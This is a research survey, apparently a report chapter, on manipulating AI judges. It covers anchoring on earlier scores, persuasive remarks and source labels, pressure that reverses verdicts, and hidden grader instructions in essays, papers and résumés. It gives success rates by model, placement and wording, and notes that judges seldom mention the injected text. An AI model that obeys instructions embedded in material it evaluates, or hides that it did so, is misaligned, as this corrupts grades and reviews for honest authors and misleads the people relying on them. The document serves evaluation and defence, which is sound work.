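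GPT-4.1's results on the creative-writing text do not fit the account that a judge treats the prior score as evidence. If it did, a prior score of 1.0 should have had a far stronger effect than one of 3.9, but the leading digit of the model's score had almost the same probabilities in both cases. The prompt also described the text as a revision, so any earlier score belonged to an earlier draft and deserved less weight than a second opinion on the same text.

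Following a guide score makes a model more accurate when that score is right. When Preiss and Yang always set the guide score to the specialists' own rating, accuracy rose in all seven of their main configurations. The largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, went from 64% to 84%. The written reviews often changed along with the scores. For instance, when the guide corrected a score that had been too high, the new review tended to contain less language about novelty and world-leading work.

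The benefit was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B with one of the prompts, which shows that a model can follow even a correct score only loosely. Without guidance, the model gave 150 of 294 reviews the wrong score, and adding the guide score corrected 69 of them. But accuracy rose only from 49% to 55%, a net gain of about 18 reviews, so the model must have changed about 51 other scores from right to wrong, even though the prompt supplied the right ones.

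In a real pipeline, the right answer isn't available to put in the prompt, so the useful test is whether an earlier verdict prevents more errors than it causes. The compliance test measured only the errors caused, because GPT-4.1 never saw a correct earlier label. GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the original classifier's errors when it saw the classifier's wrong labels. On the messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 made 52 mistakes without seeing the labels, and seeing them would presumably have prevented some of those mistakes. If it had prevented more than 23, showing the labels would have improved accuracy overall.

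A judge has the least reason to follow an earlier score when that score came from the same model, as it often does when a system revises a text until it passes. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls made essay scores more stable but no more accurate, because the model repeats its own bias. An earlier score from the same judge therefore adds little information, but its errors carry over into the next score. If the earlier score has a weight of 0.27, a first score 2 points too low would lower the next one by about half a point.

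## Can praise, confidence and polished wording raise a score without giving an order?

The student who wrote about cars in the city centre could mention that a teacher had praised the essay, or rewrite its opening in a more confident tone. Both changes are suggestions that don't tell the judge what to do or add an argument about traffic.

Suggestions probably work because a judge has to estimate quality from the words in front of it. In the training data of language models, good work tends to have certain features, which an author can copy without improving the work. For example, *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges changing their ratings when they read that a text has been polished or revised. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) gives examples from code, where citing an official style guide may earn credit although it does not show that the program works.

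| Suggestion | What the judge may take it to indicate |
|---|---|
| Claim of quality | Someone competent has checked the work |
| Citation of authority | The author has done research |
| Confident tone | The author knows the answer |
| Flattery | The exchange is friendly and calls for a friendly reply |
| Named source | The work is as good as that source's usual work |
| Wording that judges tend to reward | The text resembles work that earned high ratings in training |

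### Rewording only the abstract

*Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* tested the last of these on rejected conference papers, 40 written by people and 40 by AI. Over several rounds, a language model reworded each paper's abstract, which made up about 3.5% of the paper. In each round, an AI reviewer rated the paper with every new version of the abstract, and the next round started from the highest-rated version. The researchers tried three kinds of rewording: restating the abstract with the same meaning, writing a new one from a summary of the paper, and exaggerating the paper's claims.

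They then compared eight reviews of the original paper with eight of the reworded one. Rewording counted as a success if it raised the average rating by a statistically significant amount. With the best of the three versions for each paper, it succeeded about 38% of the time. In the successful cases, ratings on the 10-point scale rose by an average of 1.31 when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 0.88 when GPT 5.4 Mini was. These averages leave out the failures, so an author trying this should expect a smaller gain. With three attempts at a 5% significance threshold, up to about 14% of papers would also show a success by chance.

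The success rate was above 50% for papers that the AI reviewer had first marked as rejects and below 30% for borderline papers. Low-rated papers have more room to rise, and regression to the mean may also explain some of the difference. The method worked less well on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where writing a new abstract succeeded for 20% of papers with Gemini and 5% (one paper) with GPT. Those papers are longer, and their abstracts make up only about 1.5% of the text.

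To keep the scientific content the same, the researchers changed only the abstract. When a new version was meant to preserve the abstract's meaning, the rewording model also compared it with the original and discarded it if the meaning differed. For abstracts written from a summary, the model was only instructed to stay faithful to the summary, and the exaggerated abstracts could claim more than the paper supports. The researchers define a fair rewording as one that human experts would rate about the same as the original, but they report no human ratings of the reworded papers.

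### Is clearer wording a real merit?

This study's rubric gave marks for presentation, so some of the increase may have been deserved. However, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation, and a new abstract cannot make an experiment sounder. The new abstracts written from summaries were also slightly less predictable to an older language model, GPT-2 XL, which suggests that smoother prose was not the cause. But predictability is a crude measure of clarity. A good abstract might also help a reviewer notice that the experiments support the claims.

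A larger study, *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026), found a smaller effect. The open model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed 984 papers on language processing and made superficial edits in response, for up to ten rounds. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the model reviewed the unedited papers again, 27% of scores rose and 28% fell, so noise accounts for much of the 36%. Allowing the model to invent evidence did not help, with 36% of scores rising and 28% falling. This may be because the additions contradicted other parts of the paper or because the model seldom invented any. Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether the superficial edits improved the papers, because some reorganised the text and no human reviewers compared the versions.

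Mathematics offers a stricter test because presentation doesn't change whether a solution is correct. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added seven kinds of persuasive remark to flawed solutions and had 14 judges score them for correctness from 0 to 5. The largest increase in their main results was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one set of problems rose from 3.88 to 4.19.

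Hwang and colleagues averaged each remark's effect over only the cases in which the score rose. The table shows these averages alongside the average over all 24 combinations of four judges and six problem sets.

| Remark added to the solution | Average where the score rose | Average over all 24 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has approved similar work before | +3.6% | +3.2% |
| An expert has checked the solution | +2.5% | +1.5% |
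| The author's effort deserves a fair return | +2.3% | +2.2% |
| The solution fits the judge's own values | +2.3% | +1.8% |
| Most people agree with the solution | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Flattery | +1.2% | +0.4% |
| Appeal to pity | +0.9% | −1.0% |

Flattery had very little effect overall, and appeals to pity or popular opinion lowered scores. GPT-4o gave lower scores on all six sets when the solution claimed that most people agreed with it. The most effective remark, which mentioned the judge's earlier approvals, resembles an anchor.

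*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same kind of test on computer programs. It collected 200 programming tasks in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect program per task, and asked judges whether each program was correct. Adding a comment that declared the code correct raised GPT-4o's acceptance of incorrect Python programs from 37% to 49%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 17% to 42%. Comments that presented the programmer as an expert had much smaller and less consistent effects, while those that presented the programmer as a beginner usually lowered acceptance, even of correct programs.

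Moon and colleagues also made some programs harder to read by replacing meaningful variable names with random strings of 24 letters. Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 48% of the incorrect Python programs, up from 37%. Clarity cannot explain this increase. The researchers suggest that the judge may have treated long names as a sign of sophistication.

These experiments answer the objection for claims, appeals and superficial complexity. To answer it for polished prose, researchers would need human experts to rate both versions of a paper without knowing which one a model had reworded. A suggestion can also shift judgments without looking like persuasion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer fixed and found that an ordinary, plausible explanation shifted judgments about as much as a deliberately persuasive one.

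### When a suggestion lowers the score

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 features that might bias a judge. Four concern style: extra detail, length, step-by-step reasoning and emotional tone. The other seven are references to authority, factual errors, demographic cues, gender cues, popular opinion, irrelevant details and the name of a well-known source. GPT-4o worked each feature into good answers to 50 questions, and six judges scored the altered answers from 1 to 10.

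Almost all the altered answers scored lower, on average, than the originals. GPT-4o's average score fell from 9.12 to 8.78 for wordier answers, to 4.00 for answers with factual errors, and to 3.94 for answers with an irrelevant or incorrect reference to an authority. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 penalised factual errors even more heavily. A factual error should lower an answer's score, and a false reference may deserve a lower score too.

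The original answers already scored above 9, so they had little room to rise, unlike the flawed maths solutions. The score of 3.94 is puzzling because Gao and colleagues had kept only altered answers that a GPT-4o judge rated at least 9. A stricter prompt in the final scoring could explain the difference. JudgeLM, a smaller model trained for judging, was more lenient about style, giving wordy and elaborate answers averages of about 8.8.

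A judge can probably recognise an irrelevant citation in a good answer and mark the answer down, yet still accept a claim of correctness when it cannot easily check the work. That would explain why these results differ from those for maths and code, but no study here has varied both the quality of the work and the judge's ability to check it.

### Naming a source

The stated source of a text can affect its rating even when the text stays the same. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated how much they agreed with each statement, first without a source and then with nine different attributions, such as a person from France or another language model. This produced 192,000 ratings.

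Average agreement was above 90% when no source was given, and it fell for all four models when they read that the author was a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, about 6 percentage points on average and 24 points on international politics. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was a person from China, reasoning that a Chinese author should support the One-China principle. The model was therefore checking the statement against its expectations of the author, which is different from trusting a prestigious name. Germani and Spitale measured agreement, not quality, so essay marks may not fall by the same amount.

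Prestige can also raise ratings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) asked a language model to rate business models and added a sentence naming a backer to the prompt. Ratings were 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the backer was Peter Thiel or Elon Musk than when it was someone unknown. The backer's name steered the ratings, which were supposed to describe the business model itself.

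Naming the judge as the author has a less predictable effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), identical material scored about 4.9 on average when the label credited the judge and 4.5 when it credited another source. But three of the four models in the study by Germani and Spitale agreed less with statements when told that they had written them. A judge's explanation may not reveal the influence of such labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges preferred answers labelled as an expert's to those labelled as an ordinary person's, and ranked answers attributed to language models and unknown sources lower still. They rarely mentioned the human or machine labels in their written reasons.

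### Pressing a judge to change its verdict

Authority also matters after a judge has given its verdict. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each choose the better answer in 100 pairs, then challenged their choices. When the researchers repeated the original question, 2 of 200 verdicts changed, and none changed after a neutral request to reconsider. Challenges in favour of the rejected answer reversed 49% of verdicts.

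Each challenge took one of three forms: an expression of doubt, a claim that outside experts disagreed, or reasons for preferring the other answer. The appeal to experts reversed 74% of verdicts. If each form made up a third of the challenges, the other two must have reversed about 37% on average. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved the verdict away from them.

In a second test, the researchers chose which answer to support regardless of the judge's first verdict. Challenges reversed 19% of verdicts overall, and appeals to experts reversed 32%. However, the judges picked the supported answer 49% of the time, slightly less often than after a neutral request. This fits poorly with the first test, because the supported answer should have gained about 25 percentage points if judges gave way to half of the challenges that opposed their verdict and ignored the rest.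 The second test therefore shows that an appeal to authority can change a verdict, but not that it can reliably move the verdict toward a chosen answer.

Dutta and Moharir also issued the three challenges one after another. After the expression of doubt, 10% of verdicts differed from the original. The share rose to 39% after the appeal to experts and fell to 19% after the argument, so some judges returned to their first choice. An author can use this pressure only if the system lets them reply to the judge, for example when appealing a mark.

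## What happens when the judged text contains instructions to the grader?

A writer can ask for a score directly by including an instruction to the grader in the text. The student who wrote about cars in the city centre could end the essay with an instruction for the grading software to award full marks. A human marker would find this odd and go on marking the essay. A language model may obey, because its developers trained it to follow instructions.

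### Why a judge might obey

After the first stage of its training, a language model can only continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of requests followed by helpful replies, and then by rewarding the replies that people or other models prefer. As a result, an instruction in the input makes the model more likely to produce text that follows it. In most of these examples, the request comes from the person the model is supposed to help, so the model learns little about requests that appear in the text it is given to read.

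Suppose the student's added sentence raises the logit of "5" by 2 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probabilities of the marks 3, 4 and 5 change from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 to 0.07, 0.17 and 0.76. The written mark rises from 4 to 5, and the expected score rises from 4.10 to 4.69.

Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by their source. The system message, written by the application's developer, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages, then documents, web pages and anything else the model reads. Some training examples contain conflicts, such as a document that tells the model to drop the user's task, and the model is rewarded for continuing the task. Others contain harmless requests that fit the task, so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. If the training works, the sentence at the end of the student's essay affects the mark no more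 than any other irrelevant sentence.

The model learns this ranking from training examples, so it can fail on wording or layouts that differ from them. The ranking also works only when the model can see that the grading instructions and the judged text differ in rank. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) put the judge's role and output format in the system message and the paper being judged in the user message, which gave the model a clear reason to prefer the grading instructions. When the rubric and the essay share one message, as in Rangel and Davalos's prompt, both have the same rank, and the model has to work out from the content which instructions are the teacher's.

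### Plain instructions in 144 papers

Wanjura and colleagues collected 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers from SSRN, an online archive. The five grading criteria were clarity of purpose, structure, use of evidence, depth of analysis and writing quality. The researchers kept the scores for papers without inserted instructions near the middle of the scale, so that the scores had room to rise.

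The researchers wrote two instructions that demanded full marks: a single sentence, and a long paragraph that claimed authority over everything before it. They made six altered versions of each paper by inserting one of the instructions at the beginning, middle or end, and also kept a clean version. The models graded each of the seven versions ten times.

The instructions raised scores from the three frontier models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of 10. Opus 4.5's scores hardly changed with any version, and GPT-5.2's changed only slightly, with or without reasoning. But Gemini 3 Pro's scores for the long research papers rose by more than 10 percentage points when the instruction was at the beginning or in the middle, though not when it was at the end. Scores from GPT-4o mini, a small model from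 2024, rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

The long paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on the frontier models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

A teacher who reads the judge's comments would rarely learn that a paper contained an instruction to the grader. The frontier models mentioned the instruction in only 1.4% of the gradings in which it was present. They mentioned it 4.1% of the time when it was in the middle of the paper and 0.1% of the time when it was at the beginning or the end. GPT-4o mini never mentioned it.

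Models that didn't mention the long paragraph may have been obeying it, because it also told the judge not to mention it. The frontier models mentioned the long version in 0.6% of gradings and the short one in 2.3%. They rarely mentioned even the short version, so the request for silence cannot be the main reason for their silence. The models had a grading task to complete, and nobody had asked them to report anything unusual.

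### Larger effects in other tests

A test on Estonian school essays found a much bigger shift. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, added a one-sentence command to the end of each of 100 essays by ninth-graders from a trial of the national exam. GPT-4.1 marked each essay in nine separate calls, one for each criterion. The total rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, or 24 percentage points. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and the largest gain was 16.

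GPT-4.1's totals for the full set of ninth-grade essays averaged about 17.8 without the sentence. If the 100 essays were typical, their scores could rise by about 9 points, and the sentence produced roughly 70% of that possible gain. Karjus and colleagues told the model that the essay was between quotation marks, but they did not warn it about instructions inside them. They also sent the rubric and the essay as a single input. They call this a small investigation, and they tested only one model and one sentence.

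The benchmark by Li and colleagues covers 12 models and 898 papers from three conferences. The researchers placed one short instruction asking for a positive review at the start of each paper. The table shows the share of papers that reached 8 out of 10 with the instruction, among those that had scored below 8 without it. The last column converts the ICLR 2025 result into a share of all the papers from that conference.

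| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2025, share of all papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.1% | 91.9% | 25.8% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.8% | 57.7% | 12.4% | 5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 8.0% | 8.1% | 7.0% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 70.9% | 65.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% | 8% |
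| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 7.6% | 3.8% | 3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 44.1% | 46.2% | 26.5% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 47.4% | 25.0% | 2% |

The table leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which gave so many papers a score of 8 or higher that only about eight ICLR 2025 papers were left to promote.

The instruction also seemed to soften the written reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5's scores rarely rose, but 39% of its reviews of low-scoring papers contained fewer negative points than they did without the instruction. Without a second clean run, it is hard to know how much of this reduction is ordinary variation between reviews.

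Sahoo and colleagues found an even wider gap between models. They tested 13 judges with 15 kinds of text added to the end of the paper. Some contained disguised orders, some presented the grading as a different task, such as a software test, and some contained made-up endorsements. The eight open models judged 200 documents, including 30 conference templates with no scientific content. The most effective texts raised the acceptance rate by 86 percentage points for Mistral Small 22B and by 82 for Gemma 3 27B.

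The five commercial models judged a subset of 50 documents, so each document counts for about 2 percentage points. The largest increase in acceptance rate was 13 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the 15 texts changed the acceptance rate of GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's scores rose by up to 1.84 points out of 35, too little to change a decision.

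Some of the increases among the open models may have little to do with following the inserted instructions. Tulu 3 8B's acceptance rate rose by 35 percentage points with 11 of the 15 texts, although the texts differed widely. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that the model stopped evaluating and fell back on a default score. They compared the results with those for unaltered papers, so they can't rule out that any strange passage at the end would have had the same effect.

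Invented endorsements often backfired. A claim that a workshop had unanimously supported the paper lowered the score GPT-5 gave by about 1 point out of 35 and the score Falcon 3 10B gave by about 4. Scores also fell when flawed maths solutions included a claim that most people agreed with them.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. In the benchmark, OpenAI's models became more resistant with each generation. GPT-4o mini promoted 94% of low-scoring NeurIPS papers, compared with 53% for GPT-4.1 mini, 8% for GPT-5 mini and 0.3% for GPT-5.4. Google's Flash models show no such trend. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from May 2026, was about as easy to steer as Gemini 2.5 Flash, from June 2025. A newer model is therefore not necessarily more resistant, and the difference probably comes from how each company trains its models.

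A model's size is also a poor guide to whether it will resist. GPT-5.4 mini resisted, while the much larger Qwen3-235B often did not. In the test by Sahoo and colleagues, most of the texts that steered Gemma 3 27B barely affected Qwen3 30B, a model of nearly the same size. One kind of text still raised Qwen3 30B's acceptance rate by 37.5 percentage points, so a model that resists most of these texts may still be steered by another.

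Counting only low-scoring papers instead of all papers can reverse a comparison between models. Among low-scoring ICLR 2025 papers, the Gemini models promoted more than twice the share that GPT-4o mini did. Among all ICLR 2025 papers, GPT-4o mini promoted more, because it had scored 60% of them below 8, compared with only about 14% for the Gemini models. The share of papers that qualify for a restricted count can differ even more between versions of one model. Going by the accept rates that Guo found, a count of only rejected papers would start with 18% of the papers for Claude Opus 4.6 and 88% for Opus 5.5. Restricting the count to low scores also lets regression to the mean add to the apparent effect.

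A cutoff of 8 makes strict judges look more resistant to embedded instructions than they are. GPT-5.4 mini never promoted a paper, but it also gave almost no clean paper an 8, and its scores still rose for 22% of the low-scoring NeurIPS papers. An average doesn't show how the increases are distributed. The mean rise of 0.26 points that Wanjura and colleagues found for the frontier models could come from a tiny increase for every paper or from an increase of 5 points for about 5% of them, and the difference would matter a great deal to a teacher.

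The same model can look resistant in one study and vulnerable in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash promoted 65 to 71% of low-scoring papers in the benchmark, but its acceptance rate rose by at most 4 percentage points in the test by Sahoo and colleagues. As a share of all papers, the benchmark's figures fall to 9% for ICLR 2025, 19% for ICLR 2023 and 32% for NeurIPS 2022, which are still higher than the 4-point rise.

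The prompts may explain some of the difference in results. Sahoo and colleagues required a score and a justification for each of seven criteria, while Li and colleagues asked for one overall rating. To raise a total across seven criteria, an instruction has to change several scores, each with a written justification. However, GPT-4.1 also scored the Estonian essays criterion by criterion, with an explanation before each score, and the instruction still worked very well. The two studies of Gemini 2.5 Flash also differ in the position and wording of the added text, which matter too.

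Li and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash with the instruction at four positions in the ICLR 2023 papers. An instruction at the end promoted 87% of the low-scoring papers, compared with 67% at the top and about 50% in between. In the experiment by Wanjura and colleagues, GPT-4o mini was also most vulnerable to instructions at the end. But Gemini 3 Pro, from the same developer and generation as Flash, ignored instructions at the end and followed some of those placed earlier. Testing only one position can therefore miss a model's weakness.

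The effect of document length is harder to assess, because the long SSRN papers that produced Gemini 3 Pro's large shifts also differ from the student papers in subject, authorship and quality. Length alone cannot explain why GPT-4o mini promoted 92% of the benchmark's low-scoring papers from ICLR 2023 and 26% of those from ICLR 2025. Both sets consist of full conference papers, and the rating scale and the instruction were the same.

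Wording made the largest difference for Gemini 3 Flash. An instruction that named the desired score promoted every low-scoring paper, while one that only forbade criticism promoted 32%. Naming the score specifies the token the model has to write, but a ban on criticism affects the score only through the review. Repeating an instruction up to nine times did not make it more effective.

A demand to disregard earlier instructions did not help either. A plain request for a positive review promoted 77% of the papers, and the same request with that demand in front promoted 67%. The set contained fewer than 100 papers, so chance may explain the difference. Developers may also have trained their models on so many examples of this demand that it now serves as a warning sign. In the experiment by Wanjura and colleagues, the version that claimed the most authority worked best, but it was also longer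 and repeated its demand for each criterion.

### Judges from the second half of 2026

Most of the models in these studies are several generations old. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5. Each judge compared two answers to a question, and the worse answer ended with one of three additions: a note to the evaluator, a fake system message or a simple claim to be correct. Subramanian measured the share of correct verdicts that became wrong when the text was added.

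| Judge | Note to the evaluator | Fake system message | Claim to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 5.0% |

The note reversed 77.3% of the correct verdicts of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and the fake system message reversed 42.8%.

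Claude Haiku 5.5 became more accurate when the worse answer carried the note, choosing correctly in 88.1% of the pairs with it and 74.6% without it. On 300 pairs, the note turned about 45 wrong verdicts into right ones and only about 5 right ones into wrong ones. Subramanian concludes that the judge treats the note as evidence against the answer. This hurts a dishonest author who adds the note, and it could also hurt an honest one, such as a student whose essay about AI quotes such an instruction.

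These low rates apply to judges that had been warned, because every prompt in the experiment told the judge to ignore claims about grading. With no unwarned judges for comparison, the low rates may be due to the warning, better training, or both. The judges also compared two answers instead of scoring one. Subramanian wrote the added texts, and the same models might respond differently to an instruction that someone had refined over many attempts.

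Subramanian also tested 14 decision models, which return a probability for each possible answer without writing any text and are cheap enough to run on very large numbers of texts. The note reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts and 49% of Mercury-Decide's, although the two models were about equally accurate on ordinary pairs. Developers therefore can't infer resistance from accuracy and have to test for it separately. In Kev, the only family with three sizes, the share of reversed verdicts rose with size, from 23% for the smallest model to 32% for the middle one and 36% for the largest.

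A review system can react differently from the model inside it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several complete paper-reviewing systems on papers with added instructions. The system with the smallest average score change, MLR, gives Claude each paper as both text and page images, and the instruction is not visible in the images. The researchers think this mismatch helped, along with the system's emphasis on understanding the paper. Even so, the changes in MLR's scores had a standard deviation of 1.85, so some scores changed a lot despite the small average.

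### Hidden instructions in published work

An author who hides an instruction in a paper is counting on a reviewer using AI, which is likely. The AI conference AAAI-26 gave every submission to its main track an AI review alongside the human ones. Guo cites a survey of reviewers for ICML 2026, another large AI conference, in which 22.5% of those barred from using language models said they had used one anyway.

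In November 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis confirmed that it had retracted an article from *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained phrases asking an AI for a positive review. The publisher said that including them breached its editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026). Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reported that the authors confirmed inserting the instructions. The retraction is evidence of an attempt to steer a review, but it doesn't show that the attempt succeeded.

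A simple text search can find such instructions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes how Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, searched Google Scholar for typical phrases and found one in a figure in a preprint. The journal version did not contain it, so the journal's readers would not have seen an instruction that could have reached a reviewer in an earlier draft.

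Conferences and governments have begun to write rules against hidden instructions to language models. ICLR's 2026 policy classifies such instructions as research misconduct, as Li and colleagues note, so an author can break the rule even if the instruction has no effect on the review. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) lists new guidelines in South Korea that ban hidden prompts.

The practice has also appeared in court filings, which judges and their staff may use AI to summarise. A report from August 2026 on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page describes a plaintiff without a lawyer who hid instructions to AI in court documents, and did so again in new filings after being caught.

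## What happens when a threshold turns the score into a decision?

When the prompt contained an earlier mark of 3, the expected score of the student's essay on cars fell from 4.10 to 3.82. If the school uses a threshold gate, a rule that passes only essays scoring at least 4, the student now fails. A small shift can reverse the decision when the score is near the cutoff, while a much larger shift may not change it when the score is further away.

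### How a small shift changes the acceptance rate

Suppose a judge's scores for a batch of essays follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the gate accepts every score of at least c, the share of essays that pass is

A = Φ((μ − c) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If steering adds δ to every score, the acceptance rate changes by

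ΔA = Φ((μ + δ − c) / σ) − Φ((μ − c) / σ)

The table applies this formula to a cutoff of 4, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a shift of 0.25. The figures are illustrations.

| Mean before steering | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.1% | 0.6% | +0.5 |
| 3.6 | 21% | 38% | +17 |
| 3.875 | 40% | 60% | +20 |

A batch with a mean of 3.6 has many scores just below 4, and the shift moves them over the cutoff. The effect is largest when the cutoff lies midway between the old mean and the new one, as in the last row. It also depends on the spread of the scores. With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the same shift at a mean of 3.6 would add about 10 percentage points instead of 17. Decisions can therefore be especially easy to change when a judge gives nearly all texts the same two or three marks and the cutoff falls among those marks.

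The pass rate for weak texts rises by only about half a percentage point, but that is more than a fourfold increase. Out of a million weak texts, about 6,200 would pass instead of 1,350, which matters to anyone filtering billions of web pages.

The formula also assumes that every text shifts by the same amount. In the experiment with reworded abstracts, *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* found larger shifts for weaker papers. Where rewording succeeded, the average rating rose by at least 1.25 points for papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and by about 0.75 for borderline ones. Some reviews went from 3, a clear rejection, to 6, just above the acceptance threshold. Low scores therefore keep texts below the threshold only when the shifts are small. If the batch with a mean of 2.5 gained a full point, its acceptance rate would rise from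 0.1% to 16%.

### Who gets through

Usually only some authors try to steer the judge. Let a share q of them do so, with an acceptance rate of A₁, while the others have an acceptance rate of A₀. The share of steered texts among those accepted is

qA₁ / (qA₁ + (1 − q)A₀)

If 5% of submitters in the batch with a mean of 3.6 gain a full point by steering the judge, 88% of them pass, compared with 21% of everyone else. They then make up about 18% of those who pass. Out of 1,000 submitters, 50 steer the judge and 44 of them pass, although only about 11 would have passed without steering.

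Honest authors lose nothing if the gate accepts every text that scores 4 or higher. But if it can accept only 212 texts, the number that would have passed without steering, the cutoff has to rise to about 4.06, and about 32 honest authors lose their places.

The earlier figure of 1% for hidden text in résumés comes from *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 196,682 résumés. More than 90% of the hidden passages contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills, which is closer to false evidence than to steering. If 1% of applicants gained a full point in the example above, they would make up about 4% of those accepted.

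When places are limited, steering becomes less useful as more people try it. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, had two older models rank ten résumés for an IT support job. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, adding a sentence of praise to one résumé raised it an average of 4.2 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.6 with GPT-4o mini. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the gain shrank as more résumés included the sentence, falling to nearly zero when eight of the ten did. With a fixed cutoff, one person's gain doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of passing. If everyone in the earlier example gained a full point, 88% would pass.

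Baxi and colleagues also tested a pool in which five candidates had ten years of experience and five had five years. When one of the weaker résumés contained an embedded instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked it an average of 6.5 places higher. If the stronger candidates normally take the top five places, the weaker ones rank eighth on average, so a gain of that size puts a weaker candidate near the top.

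### Acceptance rates with an earlier score in the prompt

In the anchoring experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, a text passed if it scored at least 4 out of 5. The table shows the average shift in score and the change in acceptance rate when the prompt included a low prior score and the rest of the revision record.

| Judge | Shift in mean score | Change in acceptance, in percentage points |
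|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −8.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −5.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −3.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | +4.19 |

Gemma-2-9B lost more acceptances than DeepSeek-R1, although its mean score fell only about a quarter as much. Presumably more of Gemma's scores lay just above the cutoff. The increases for the two larger Llama models are too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

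Two of the texts that GPT-4.1 judged show why the columns can differ. The average score for the creative writing piece fell further than the summary's, but only to 4.36, so the piece still passed. The summary's average ended at 3.82, below the cutoff.

The researchers chose texts that would typically score between 3 and 5, so many of the scores were close to the cutoff. Acceptance would probably change less in a pipeline that handles a wider range of quality.

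### Labels have a built-in cutoff

A judge that labels a passage "relevant" or "irrelevant" also has a cutoff, even if it never gives a score. At temperature 0 it writes whichever label is more probable, so with two labels the cutoff is a probability of 50%. Suppose added words raise the logit of "relevant" by 0.5. A passage with a 45% probability of being labelled relevant rises to 57% and its label changes, while one at 5% rises only to 8% and keeps its label. Rewards in training can also be yes-or-no.

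A developer can also ask for a graded score and choose the cutoff, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends. Each cutoff produces a different yes-or-no judge, so when two judges are compared at their default settings, the differences may come more from their cutoffs than from their judgment. A judge that never changes its verdict would look perfectly resistant to steering, but it would also miss every real change in quality.

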